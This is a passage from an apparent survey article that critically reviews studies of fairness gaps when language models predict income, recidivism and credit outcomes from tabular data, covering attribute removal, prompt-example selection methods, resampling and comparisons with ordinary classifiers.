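GPT-3.5 could have learned about the people in Adult from the dataset itself, as well as from general human writing. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models had seen well-known tables during training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could name Adult's features, list their possible values and reproduce the first rows of the file word for word, but showed no sign of having memorized later rows. The premise that the model had no training on the table is therefore not strictly true. Still, exposure to Adult would not explain the exaggeration, because the model would have learned from it that most men in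 the dataset were not high earners.

If stereotypes in the training text cause the gaps, a model with weaker stereotypes should have smaller ones. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) provides a rough test by comparing two ordinary Gemma models with VaultGemma, whose training method limits how much any single text can influence the model. In one set of sentence pairs, VaultGemma preferred the stereotyped sentence 58% of the time, against 63% and 64% for the others, but it was not consistently fairer on tables. All three models did so poorly on the table tasks that this result is weak evidence, but it leaves the link between stereotypes and decisions unconfirmed. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) note in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* that it remains unclear whether reducing a model's social biases improves group fairness, which also depends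 on the data for the task.

### Removing sex from the record

Deleting the sex field cut GPT-3.5's parity gap on Adult from 39.9 to 28.7 points and its equal opportunity gap from 48.3 to 27.3. The rest of the record was unchanged, so the model must have been using the recorded sex directly. Although this is the clearest result in the study, it does not show that language models are special in this respect. Liu and colleagues did not retrain the random forest and the neural network without sex, and the gaps for those models might have shrunk as well.

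The remaining parity gap was wider than the real difference in incomes. Part of it may come from proxies, since the record still included marital status and relationship. Language models may make the problem worse because they can work out a person's group from clues that nobody has listed as proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites an argument by Anthis and colleagues that, partly for this reason, general-purpose language models cannot satisfy fairness through unawareness.

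How well a model can infer a protected attribute depends on the record. Xian and colleagues deleted sex and race from COMPAS and prompted language models to infer the defendants' race. A logistic regression that used a model's answers reached a balanced accuracy of only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting the proxies for protected attributes as well can make predictions less accurate. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* points out that complex proxies are likely to be critical for predicting creditworthiness when it differs between groups.

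The removal test has since given a similar result with race. Tenorio and colleagues used 1,000 people from Adult, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of high and low earners in each group. With four or eight randomly chosen examples in the prompt, deleting race narrowed the parity gap by one to five points in all six comparisons and hardly changed accuracy. Each change is small enough to be due to chance in a test of this size, but all six were in the same direction. The models had only one or two billion parameters and no instruction tuning, so the result is weak evidence about the large chat models a bank would be likely to use.

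### Examples with flipped labels

Liu and colleagues next reversed the answers in the fifty examples, so that every high earner appeared as a low earner and vice versa. On Adult, the equal opportunity gap fell to 3.7 points, now in the women's favour. They took this as further evidence of inherent bias, which the flipped labels had counteracted. But accuracy fell to 68% for women and 61% for men, whereas predicting a low income for everyone would have been right for 87% of the women and 70% of the men.

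The gap may, however, have shrunk only because the model got worse at the task. In Tenorio and colleagues' study, a small model, Gemma 3, had no gap between Black and white people when it was given no examples, but it was right about exactly 50% of the people. With four examples, balanced by race and income, its accuracy rose to 66%, but it had a parity gap of 8 points and an equalized odds gap of 12. A perfect model would have had no parity gap on this test set, because both races had the same share of high earners.

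On Adult, GPT-3.5 still did better than guessing when the labels in its examples were flipped. It predicted a high income for 80% of the high-earning women and, by the same arithmetic as above, for about 34% of the other women. For men, the figures were 76% and 45%. A classifier trained on the flipped labels would have predicted a high income more often for the low earners than for the high earners. GPT-3.5's earlier training therefore outweighed the examples, which supports the claim that its decisions depend heavily on what it had already learned.

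The largest change was in how often GPT-3.5 predicted a high income. It answered "greater than 50K" for 40% of the women, up from 8%, and for 55% of the men, up from 34%. About three quarters of the people in Adult are low earners, so flipping the labels made "greater than 50K" the answer in about three quarters of the examples. Any general shift towards that answer tends to narrow the equal opportunity gap, because the women's true positive rate starts lower and has more room to rise. The gap could therefore have closed without any change in how the model weighs sex. The study did not test correctly labelled examples in which three quarters were high earners, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

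The other datasets do not support the argument either. On COMPAS, accuracy fell below 50% for both racial groups, so the smaller gaps did come with a loss of useful signal. On German Credit, the paper's text describes a reduction in the gaps, but its full results show the equal opportunity gap rising from 0.3 to 17 points. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 19 creditworthy women, so even a 17-point gap could be due to chance.

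### Fine-tuning and resampling

The paper gives two figures for GPT-3.5's equal opportunity gap on Adult after fine-tuning: 7.1 points in the text and 13.7 in the full results, with a standard deviation of 9.8 between runs. If 7.1 is right, the fine-tuned model's gap was smaller than both the network's (12.3) and the forest's (19.5), but if 13.7 is right, it was about the same as the network's.

Either figure is hard to reconcile with the abstract, where Liu and colleagues write that the gap after solved examples or fine-tuning is "still larger than that in traditional machine learning models". Their fine-tuning section describes the gaps as "comparable and sometimes significantly better". The full results support the latter description on Adult and COMPAS. On German Credit, the fine-tuned model had wider gaps than both classifiers, and wider gaps than the original model had without any examples.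 The abstract's claim also fits the fifty-example results on Adult. Fine-tuning on Adult, however, could largely override whatever GPT-3.5 had already learned about men's and women's incomes.

The last experiment changed the make-up of the training data. Oversampling adds records from the smaller group, and undersampling drops records from the larger one. These are the equal opportunity gaps on Adult, in points:

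| Model | Original training data | Oversampled | Undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 13.7 | 22.6 | 14.3 |
| Random forest | 19.5 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Neural network | 12.3 | 10.2 | 20.6 |

Liu and colleagues contrast GPT-3.5 with ordinary classifiers, for which resampling usually helps. But undersampling widened the neural network's gap by 8 points and GPT-3.5's by less than one. GPT-3.5's results also varied so much between runs that even the increase after oversampling is uncertain. There is no strong reason to expect resampling to work here, because adding women to the training data does not change the share of women who are high earners. The model can still learn the link between sex and income.

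### Predicting an outcome and deciding one

With the Adult prompt, a model predicts a person's income. A model that correctly predicts lower incomes for women is describing inequality, and it might still recommend equal treatment if asked to set salaries. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested whether six newer models distinguish prediction from recommendation. They wrote 697 scenarios in fields such as hiring, housing and criminal justice, each with two equally qualified candidates, one of them from a historically privileged group. The models had to pick which candidate was likely to do better and, separately, which one should.

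Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 distinguished most sharply between deciding and predicting. They treated the candidates equally more often when deciding, by 52 and 55 percentage points on average. In one hiring scenario, Opus predicted that the privileged candidate would get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when it had to decide. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 2 points when the prompt did not force it to pick someone. When the models had to pick, all six favoured whichever candidate came first in the prompt. After Bhargava and colleagues averaged over both orders, the remaining preference was for the marginalized candidate.

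A gap in income predictions therefore does not reliably show how some newer models would decide. The scenarios do not show how the models would treat real applicants, whose records differ in many ways besides sex and race.

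## The case that fairness depends on how the prompt is built

Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues may have reached conflicting verdicts on GPT-3.5 because neither team was measuring a fixed property of the model. On this view, the examples and instructions in the prompt largely determine how a language model treats each group, so a bank or hospital could make its decisions fairer by changing the prompt, without retraining the model. The eight prompts that Li and colleagues tried had no consistent effect, but later studies searched for good prompts systematically and report larger improvements. The three main later studies used models from 2024 or earlier.

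### Changing who appears in the examples

In *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, Hu, Liu and Du (2024) tested text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on Adult and the Taiwan credit default data. Their prompts usually contained eight solved examples. They varied the share of examples describing women, whom they treat as the minority group in both datasets, and the share with each outcome.

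The test sample had 512 people, half of them women, with a base rate of 50% in both groups, so a perfect model would have no parity gap. The results below are for GPT-3.5 on Adult, in percent and percentage points. The equalized odds gap is the larger of its two components, and the "searched" examples come from a method explained later.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
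|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 22.3 | 32.0 |
| Random, half women, both incomes | 73.1 | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| Random, all women, both incomes | 73.3 | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| Random, all women, one income | 72.3 | 15.6 | 19.1 |
| Searched, half women, both incomes | 73.4 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Searched, all men, both incomes | 73.6 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Searched, all women, both incomes | 77.9 | 6.6 | 10.9 |

The figures for random examples are averages over five draws. Adding any examples narrowed the parity gap by more than 5 points, while replacing the men among them with women narrowed it by only 1 more point. That 1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the gap with all-women examples ranged from 14.5 to 18.0 points across draws.

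The other models responded very differently. On the credit data, GPT-4 Turbo had a parity gap of 29.7 points without examples and 5.5 points with examples split evenly between men and women, at nearly the same accuracy. Text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 had parity gaps under 4 points without examples, and every mix of examples widened their equalized odds gaps. For Claude 3 Sonnet on Adult, examples raised accuracy from 66% to between 73% and 75% but also widened the parity gap from 6 points to between 11 and 15.

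A cleaner experiment suggests that the recorded sex in the examples does matter. When Hu and colleagues took a set of women and changed only their recorded sex to male, GPT-3.5's parity gap on Adult rose from 14.5 to 22.7 points. When they relabelled a set of men as women, it fell from 20.3 to 16.8. Half the people in each set were high earners, so the model may predict high incomes more readily for whichever sex the high earners in the examples have. Consistent with this, after the women were relabelled as men, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted high incomes for 80% of the high-earning men in the test, up from 74%, and wrongly predicted them for more of the other men.

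### Searching for a good set of examples

Random draws leave much to chance, so Hu and colleagues designed a search for examples that work well. It has four steps:

1. Split the training data into four subgroups by sex and income. Within each, a clustering algorithm finds eight clusters of similar people, and the search keeps the five people nearest the centre of each cluster. This leaves 160 varied candidates.
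2. Draw a set of examples from one subgroup, put them in the prompt, and have the language model classify 60 validation people whose incomes are known.
3. Score the set, and give each example the average score of the sets that included it. Repeat this for ten rounds, in which examples with higher scores are more likely to be drawn. This is the "genetic" part of the method, after the way evolution favours fitter individuals.
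4. Fill the final prompt with the highest-scoring examples, in whatever mix of sex and income the user wants.

The score in the third step is

$$\alpha \max(\Delta_{\text{pred}}, p) + (1-\alpha)\max(\Delta_{\text{fair}}, p)$$

where $\Delta_{\text{pred}}$ is the improvement in predictions over a prompt without examples and $\Delta_{\text{fair}}$ is the improvement in fairness. Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which weights the two equally. The small constant $p$, here 0.05, stops a set that makes things worse from scoring zero.

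The search with all-women examples cut the parity gap to 6.6 points and raised accuracy to 77.9%, the best result on both counts. The published precision and recall imply that it also raised the share of people for whom GPT-3.5 predicted a high income to 59%, from 26% without examples. Half of all the people were high earners, so the model went from predicting too few to slightly too many.

The search helped the other mixes much less, and the share of women does not fully explain the pattern. When the prompt had four examples chosen by the search instead of eight, an all-male set produced a smaller parity gap (12.5 points) than an even mix (16.4). Each score was based on only 60 people in the validation set, so some of the highest-scoring examples may also have scored well by chance.

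### Choosing new examples for every batch

Hu and colleagues use one set of examples for everyone. *SMITE* (Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty, 2025) chooses a new set for each batch of 20 people and checks it on validation data that resembles that batch.

For each person in the batch, the method finds the 15 most similar people of the same sex in the training data. The closest of these becomes a stand-in, whose outcome is known. The 20 stand-ins form the validation set, which changes with every batch. The second-closest person becomes the first example for that member of the batch. The method then tests each person's examples separately on the stand-ins, using the error

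$$E = \alpha \pi + (1-\alpha)\psi$$

where $\pi$ is the share of wrong predictions, $\psi$ is the parity gap, and $\alpha$ is again 0.5. Whoever's examples produce the largest error gets one more, the next-closest neighbour. The method also tests all the examples together, repeats the process ten times, and keeps the combined set with the lowest error.

Chhikara and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 people from Adult and 1,000 from COMPAS, using sex as the sensitive attribute. Each cell below gives the accuracy followed by the parity gap.

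| Model | Adult, no examples | Adult, closest neighbours | Adult, SMITE | COMPAS, no examples | COMPAS, closest neighbours | COMPAS, SMITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 72.8 / 22.8 | 77.4 / 18.4 | 75.8 / 14.8 | 64.5 / 21.8 | 64.4 / 21.2 | 64.6 / 17.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.4 / 21.2 | 75.5 / 18.6 | 74.6 / 15.0 | 61.4 / 26.0 | 63.7 / 23.8 | 64.8 / 20.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 67.0 / 34.0 | 71.9 / 23.0 | 73.9 / 20.2 | 61.2 / 40.0 | 63.6 / 23.6 | 64.7 / 19.0 |
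| GPT-4o-mini | 71.1 / 30.2 | 73.5 / 16.2 | 74.0 / 13.3 | 61.6 / 32.0 | 64.4 / 19.6 | 66.2 / 17.2 |

SMITE had the smallest parity gap in all eight comparisons. A simpler method, which uses each person's closest neighbour as an example, achieved much of the improvement in most of them. SMITE improved on that method by 2 to 5 points. The paper highlights a fall in Llama 3's combined error on Adult from 0.246 with random examples to 0.148, but its own formula gives 0.195.

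The method has two practical drawbacks. As written, it calls the language model 210 times to choose the examples for one batch. The examples chosen for each person also depend on who else is in the batch, so the same loan applicant could get a different answer in a different batch. Chhikara and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not provide individual fairness.

### Four ways to equalize the rates

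Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, compared four methods that directly target statistical parity between men and women. They used Adult, German Credit and two tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS) in New York state, one predicting income and the other whether a person has public health insurance.

They report a parity ratio instead of a gap. The ratio is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates. In one of their examples, a model predicts high incomes for 23% of women and 35% of men, a ratio of 0.66 and a gap of 12 percentage points.

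**Optimizing the prompt.** A language model writes a one-sentence fairness instruction, which goes into the prompt after the task description. The model is then given the fairest instruction so far and two others chosen at random, along with the parity ratio and the rates for each sex that each instruction produced, and it writes a new one. The process repeats for 100 rounds.

A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. Soft prompt tuning adjusts 50 such lists directly, so the resulting prompt no longer corresponds to readable words. The training objective penalizes the parity gap, calculated from the model's predicted probabilities instead of its final decisions. A second term in the objective keeps the predictions close to the model's original ones. The method needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

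For each person, the prompt includes examples of similar people of the same sex, labelled with the model's own zero-shot predictions. The researchers vary the share of positive examples separately for women and men, from 10% to 100%, and try all 36 combinations.

The model classifies 40 people at once and calculates the rate for each sex. If the rates differ by more than 15 points, it changes some borderline predictions.

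These are the results on Adult:

| Method | Model | Accuracy, before and after | Parity ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized prompt | Llama 3 8B | 77 → 77 | 0.78 → 0.94 |
| | Mistral 7B | 83 → 81 | 0.36 → 0.55 |
| | Mixtral 8x7B | 79 → 78 | 0.51 → 0.95 |
| Soft prompt | Llama 3 8B | 77 → 73 | 0.78 → 0.94 |
| | Mistral 7B | 83 → 75 | 0.36 → 0.90 |
| Selected examples | Llama 3 8B | 77 → 76 | 0.78 → 0.94 |
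| | Mistral 7B | 83 → 80 | 0.36 → 0.93 |
| | Mixtral 8x7B | 79 → 76 | 0.51 → 0.91 |
| Revised predictions | Llama 3 70B | 78 → 71 | 0.53 → 0.89 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 79 → 73 | 0.50 → 0.98 |

On this dataset, optimized prompts and selected examples lowered accuracy by up to 3 points, while the other two methods lowered it by 4 to 8. The effect on accuracy was less predictable on the other three datasets, ranging from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 11 for optimized prompts and from a loss of 11 to a gain of 10 for soft prompts. Revising the predictions made parity worse for both models on the health insurance task, where Llama's ratio fell from 0.81 to 0.76 and Claude's from 0.77 to 0.72.

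Cherepanova and colleagues recommend optimized prompts and selected examples for general use, and they call selecting examples the most predictable of the four methods. When the examples resembled the person being classified, raising the share of positive examples for women reliably raised the share of women who got a positive prediction. With randomly chosen examples, changing the share had no clear effect.

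That reliability comes from deliberately treating the sexes differently. A woman's prompt might show nine high earners out of ten similar women, while the prompt for a man with the same record shows three out of ten similar men. Changing the recorded sex would then also change the examples, which could well raise the flip rate. The study does not report flip rates, but it warns that revising predictions does not guarantee similar treatment for similar people.

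### Rewording the question

Small changes in a prompt's wording might also affect fairness. An appendix to the 2024 version of the paper by Cherepanova and colleagues lists the fairest and least fair of the best instructions that each search found. On Adult, Mixtral reached a parity ratio of 0.99 with an instruction to equalize the selection rate for both sexes, but only 0.55 with one to equalize the probability of the positive label. For Llama 3 8B, an instruction to balance the rates across marital statuses gave a ratio of almost 1. The same instruction applied to levels of education gave 0.67, which is worse than with no fairness instruction. The researchers say it is not always clear why particular instructions work.

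The wording also depends on who is asking. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, had Llama 2 13B rewrite questions about people in Adult as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man had asked them. Another model, OpenThinker2-7B, then predicted the incomes correctly 70% of the time for both white versions, 75% for the Black male version and 60% for the Black female version. Its answers also varied most within the Black female version. Asking each question in several wordings and taking the most common answer reduced the largest difference between groups from 0.16 to about 0.09, on a scale where zero means identical patterns of answers.

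These groups are the people asking, not the people in the table, so the result does not measure a parity gap. It is also doubtful that the rewritten questions were equivalent. In the paper's example, the "white male" version keeps the whole record of a 52-year-old manager. The "Black female" version uses caricatured slang, omits his record, and ends with Llama 2 refusing to continue because the language stereotypes people. OpenThinker answered this version incorrectly, but the question gave it no data to use. Some of the difference in accuracy may come from faulty rewriting.

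Some answers change even when the wording stays the same. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with opinion statements. Across three equivalent wordings of the question, 10.5% of the answers changed at least once, compared with 6.3% when the researchers sent an identical prompt three times. More than half of the apparent effect of wording was therefore ordinary instability. Each model's bias score moved by 5 to 14 points between wordings, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. For opinions at least, each model seems to have its own tendency, which the prompt shifts up or down.

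### Do the gains carry over?

The search methods work on more than one model. Hu and colleagues also tried theirs on Llama 3 8B, where four all-women examples gave a parity gap of 9.4 points and an accuracy of 71%. An earlier search method that considers only accuracy gave a gap of 15.2 points and an accuracy of 63%. SMITE helped all four models it was tested on, on both datasets.

However, each of these searches is repeated for every model and dataset, and none of the three studies tests whether a prompt that works for one model also works for another. The closest evidence comes from Cherepanova and colleagues, who tried hand-written instructions such as "Ignore sex completely when making predictions" on four models and found none that worked consistently.

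Bhaila, Van and colleagues (2024), in *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables*, designed a method that uses a small language model to choose prompt examples for a larger one. They create artificial records with sex assigned at random, so that it has no link to the outcome. They then train the small model on a mixture of real and artificial records to learn a few extra input tokens that capture the task. The method ranks the real training examples by how well each one predicts those tokens, and gives the highest-ranked examples to the larger model. They report that this made larger models fairer than several simpler ways of choosing examples did.

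In the homelessness study, however, Lee and colleagues found that neither manual nor automatic prompt optimization consistently improved accuracy or fairness. Without the outreach workers' notes, adding a hint about which features matter most made the 17-billion-parameter Llama less fair on average but made the 70-billion-parameter Llama fairer. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* retested methods of this kind on samples with natural proportions of each group and outcome. It found that the good fairness results of earlier studies were highly sensitive to how the evaluation was set up.

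Tenorio and colleagues compared how much the prompt and the model affect fairness. They gave three small models, which do poorly on tables, four or eight examples from Adult, using one of four strategies: choosing the examples at random, balancing them by race and income, adding an instruction to ignore race, or removing race from them. They concluded that fairness varied more with the strategy than with the model, but in their published figures the two mattered about equally. On average, the parity gap differed by about 5 points between the best and worst strategies for a given model and number of examples, and by about the same amount between the best and worst models for a given strategy and number of examples.

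No strategy was best in every case. Balancing the eight examples in the prompt cut Gemma 2's parity gap from 7 points to 1, but raised Gemma 3's from 1 point to 7 while its accuracy rose from 52% to 60%.

A study of a different task suggests that examples in the prompt have a limited effect on bias. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested which occupations language models associate with "he" and "she". With examples in the prompt, the biases of Llama 3 8B correlated at 0.90 or higher with its built-in biases, regardless of how many examples there were or whether they were stereotyped. A high correlation means that the pattern of bias stayed much the same, but its size could still change, and changing the mix of occupations in the examples did reduce it.

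### Do the gains survive at equal accuracy?

In Hu and colleagues' balanced test sample, better predictions tend to narrow the parity gap automatically. With four searched examples, the even mix and the all-women set both gave an accuracy of 76.6%, but the parity gap was 16.4 points with the even mix and 8.6 points with the all-women set. Higher accuracy therefore does not fully explain the gain from the all-women set, though this is one pair of prompts out of many.

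SMITE also does reasonably well by this standard. On COMPAS, it was slightly more accurate than the closest-neighbour method for every model and still had smaller gaps. On Adult, it was 1.6 points less accurate with Llama 3 and 0.9 points less accurate with Mixtral, but slightly more accurate with the other two models.

The results of Cherepanova and colleagues are harder to judge because of how they selected prompts. They checked accuracy on only 50 labelled people, few enough for chance to change the figure by more than 10 points. They measured parity on the test set itself and then reported prompts that did well there, so an instruction that happened to equalize the rates for those particular people would look as good as one that works on new applicants. On German Credit, no method exceeded the 70% accuracy that comes from calling every customer a good risk, so equal rates there are weak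 evidence of fair lending.

One fairness measure can improve while another worsens, even when accuracy does not change. For Mistral on the ACS income task, selected examples left accuracy at 76% and raised the parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99, but lowered the equalized odds ratio from 0.89 to 0.59. The ideal value of both ratios is 1.

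## Do comparisons with ordinary classifiers hold up?

A good prompt can narrow a language model's fairness gaps, but studies seldom compare prompting with the much older methods for reducing bias in ordinary classifiers. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, from April 2026, compares them on six tasks: Adult by sex and by race, COMPAS by sex and by race, and the Taiwan credit data by sex and by age.

### The same test for both

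The study applied eight bias-reduction methods to four ordinary classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. Three methods change the training data, for instance by weakening the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the outcome. One penalizes the classifier during training if a second model can predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's outputs. Two change some of the decisions after the classifier makes them, and two combine several classifiers. The eight methods for GPT-4o-mini all change the 16 examples in the prompt, and include the search that Hu and colleagues designed.

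Both sides had to predict outcomes for a held-out 20% of each table, over three random splits. They did not learn from the same amount of data, however. On the Taiwan credit task, a classifier trained on about 24,000 cardholders, while GPT-4o-mini saw 16. These are the averages over the eight methods, with the ordinary classifiers first and GPT-4o-mini second, in percent and percentage points:

| Task | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
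|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 83 / 78 | 10.8 / 15.4 | 9.3 / 10.3 |
| Adult, race | 84 / 79 | 6.0 / 10.6 | 6.3 / 7.0 |
| COMPAS, sex | 64 / 61 | 12.7 / 13.1 | 9.2 / 13.1 |
| Taiwan credit, sex | 81 / 67 | 1.2 / 3.7 | 0.7 / 4.6 |
| Taiwan credit, age | 81 / 68 | 3.5 / 6.8 | 2.0 / 7.3 |

Over all six tasks, the ordinary methods had parity gaps 48.3% smaller and equal opportunity gaps 59.6% smaller. Their accuracy was 11.1% higher, at roughly 76% against 69%. Much of the fairness difference comes from COMPAS by race, the task missing from the table, where GPT-4o-mini had by far its widest gaps. Without that task, the ordinary methods' gaps are only about a third smaller on both measures. On Adult, the ordinary methods and GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same equal opportunity gap.

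Averages also hide the best methods. On COMPAS by sex, a prompt with examples balanced by sex and outcome gave a parity gap of 1.5 points at 64% accuracy, and no ordinary method had a smaller gap. But the same approach gave a gap of 15.6 points on Adult, so it is hard to predict where it will work.

### Stronger models and fine-tuning

GPT-4o-mini is a small, cheap model, so the researchers repeated the Adult tests with four stronger ones. The table shows the results by sex, first with no bias reduction (and no examples for the language models), then averaged over the eight methods. Each cell gives accuracy, parity gap and equal opportunity gap.

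| Model | No bias reduction | Average of eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers | 84.9 / 18.1 / 9.6 | 83.4 / 10.8 / 9.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.8 / 26.2 / 17.9 | 78.5 / 15.4 / 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.3 / 26.2 / 31.6 | 75.0 / 20.7 / 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 / 29.0 / 14.2 | 80.4 / 24.6 / 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 75.0 / 44.5 / 49.2 | 75.2 / 15.6 / 8.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4 / 25.0 / 28.9 | 75.8 / 23.1 / 14.7 |

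The middle column is the best evidence so far for Liu and colleagues' position. They found that GPT-3.5 without examples exaggerated the real income difference between men and women, which is about 17 points in Adult. All five newer models did the same, while the ordinary classifiers stayed close to the real difference. GPT-5 was nearly as accurate as the classifiers, so low accuracy cannot explain its much wider gaps.

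The bias-reduction methods helped unevenly. With them, DeepSeek's average equal opportunity gap was slightly smaller than that of the ordinary classifiers. With one version of Hu and colleagues' search, GPT-5 reached 82.7% accuracy and an equal opportunity gap of 7.4 points, but its parity gap was still 16.3 points. Across both Adult tasks, the ordinary methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Nobody has rerun this comparison on the newer models that have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

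Fine-tuning removes the imbalance in training data between the language models and the classifiers, and the fine-tuned models did much better than the study's title suggests. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on the full training set with no bias reduction, was more accurate than the average uncorrected classifier on all six tasks. It also had a smaller equal opportunity gap on five tasks and a smaller parity gap on four. On Adult by sex, for example, it reached 87.1% accuracy with an equal opportunity gap of 5.5 points, compared with 84.9% and 9.6 points for the average classifier.

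The researchers' own comparison is stricter because it sets fine-tuned models against ordinary classifiers with bias reduction. The fine-tuned models were not significantly fairer in any of 18 comparisons, but they predicted significantly better in 9 of 24. Fine-tuning cost about $8 and took just over an hour per task and method. For a bank that already has labelled records, logistic regression with bias reduction is the obvious place to start. Most of the language models' disadvantage disappears once they can learn from the same data, so the evidence does not show that they are unfair by nature.

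### Why balanced test samples look fairer

Earlier studies of prompting reported better results for language models. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* attributes this to the test samples those studies used. In Hu and colleagues' sample, for instance, half of each sex were high earners. Real populations are not balanced this way, and the difference greatly affects the parity gap.

Take an invented model that recognizes 80% of high earners and wrongly labels 20% of low earners as high, with exactly the same error rates for men and women. Test it on 100 men and 100 women, first with realistic incomes and then with balanced ones:

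| | Men, natural | Women, natural | Men, balanced | Women, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 30 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| High earners predicted high | 24 | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Low earners predicted high | 14 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| All predicted high | 38 | 26 | 50 | 50 |

The parity gap is 12 points in the natural sample and zero in the balanced one, although the model is the same. When the true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ are equal for both groups, the gap is

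$$(t-f)\,|p_{\text{men}}-p_{\text{women}}|$$

where $p$ is a group's base rate. Here that is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 points. Balancing the outcomes makes the base rates equal, so this part of the gap vanishes.

To measure the effect, the researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on balanced and natural samples of 512 people from the Adult dataset. The average parity gap rose by 138.4%, from about 5 points to 13. They also report a 49.7% rise in the equal opportunity gap, which is odd because the share of high earners in a sample should not affect that measure.

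The whole increase in the equal opportunity gap came from the comparison by race, which rose from 7.6 points to 16.2. The gap by sex fell slightly, from 8.6 to 8.0. A natural sample of 512 people from Adult includes only about a dozen high earners who are not white, so chance alone could produce an average race gap of around 10 points. The same methods had an average race gap of 7.0 points on the full test set, which also has natural proportions but includes more than 9,000 people. So the parity result is real, but the rise in the equal opportunity gap looks like noise from small samples.

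Balanced samples are therefore less misleading than the study claims. They remove differences in base rates but leave differences in error rates, which many people would consider more important. It is a mistake to compare parity gaps from balanced and unbalanced samples, or to promise a bank the gap measured on a balanced sample. The study also did not test the ordinary classifiers on balanced samples, where their parity gaps would probably have shrunk too.

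This doesn't explain all of the earlier optimism either. Li and colleagues tested on samples with natural proportions, and their result on PISA was striking because the baseline was unusually unfair.

### Why accuracy comes first

Some models in these studies have no group gaps, and would rank first for fairness, only because they give everyone the same answer. Tenorio and colleagues tested three small models on 600 COMPAS defendants, balanced by race and by outcome so that guessing would be right half the time. Gemma 2 without examples scored exactly 50%, with gaps of zero throughout. On German Credit, VaultGemma with eight examples has a listed accuracy of zero and gaps of zero, probably because it returned no usable answers.

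Tenorio and colleagues attribute the COMPAS results to models giving every defendant the same answer, and they call the fairness figures uninformative. But Gemma 3, when given no examples, had a parity gap of 50 points, which is impossible if everyone gets the same answer. It was right about only 44% of the defendants, and the gap fell to 4 points when the researchers removed race from the records. The model could not predict reoffending, but it did sort people by race. A large gap can therefore be a warning even at chance accuracy, where a small gap means nothing.

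A useless model is harder to spot in natural samples because its accuracy can look respectable. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, one fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini had a parity gap by sex of just 1.7 points on Adult, with an accuracy of 78.7%. The gap was small because the model predicted a high income for almost nobody. The published recall implies that it recognized only about 15% of the high earners, but its accuracy stayed high because about three quarters of the people in Adult are low earners.

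About 78% of cardholders in the Taiwan credit data did not default, judging from the published figures. Predicting "no default" for everyone would therefore have been about 78% accurate, while GPT-4o-mini with examples was 67% accurate. Ordinary classifiers without bias reduction did only slightly better than that baseline, averaging 81%. Their parity gap by sex averaged only 2 points, but they predicted "no default" for around 90% of cardholders.

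The useful baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, but papers often leave it out. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) retested Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on about four million tables. It did no better than this baseline on 65 of 165 datasets. In a stroke dataset, for instance, it classified 94.9% of patients correctly, the same share as predicting no stroke for every patient. Gorla and Puduppully also surveyed five earlier papers on such models and found that none had reported this comparison.

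#### Why the examples teach so little

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, looked for the cause of this weakness in Claude Opus 4.6. They put a whole training table and the test rows into one prompt, with numbers instead of column names, and allowed the model no tools or code. They then tested five possible explanations, four of which failed:

- **Overlapping classes.** Moving the two classes apart until a straight line could separate them barely helped.
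- **The text format.** When the researchers hid the correct answer in one of up to 60 columns, the model usually found and copied it.
- **Long numbers.** Rounding the values made no difference.
- **Too many decisions at once.** Asking for half or a quarter as many predictions at a time made no difference either.

The number of columns was the important factor. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced each table's columns with random mixtures of them and varied how many mixtures the model was given. As the number grew, eight ordinary methods stayed level or improved, since more mixtures preserve more of the original information, but Opus got worse. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always giving the most common answer. Opus also got worse on artificial problems that depended on only two features when the researchers spread those features across as many as 64 columns.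 They do not know what inside the model causes this.

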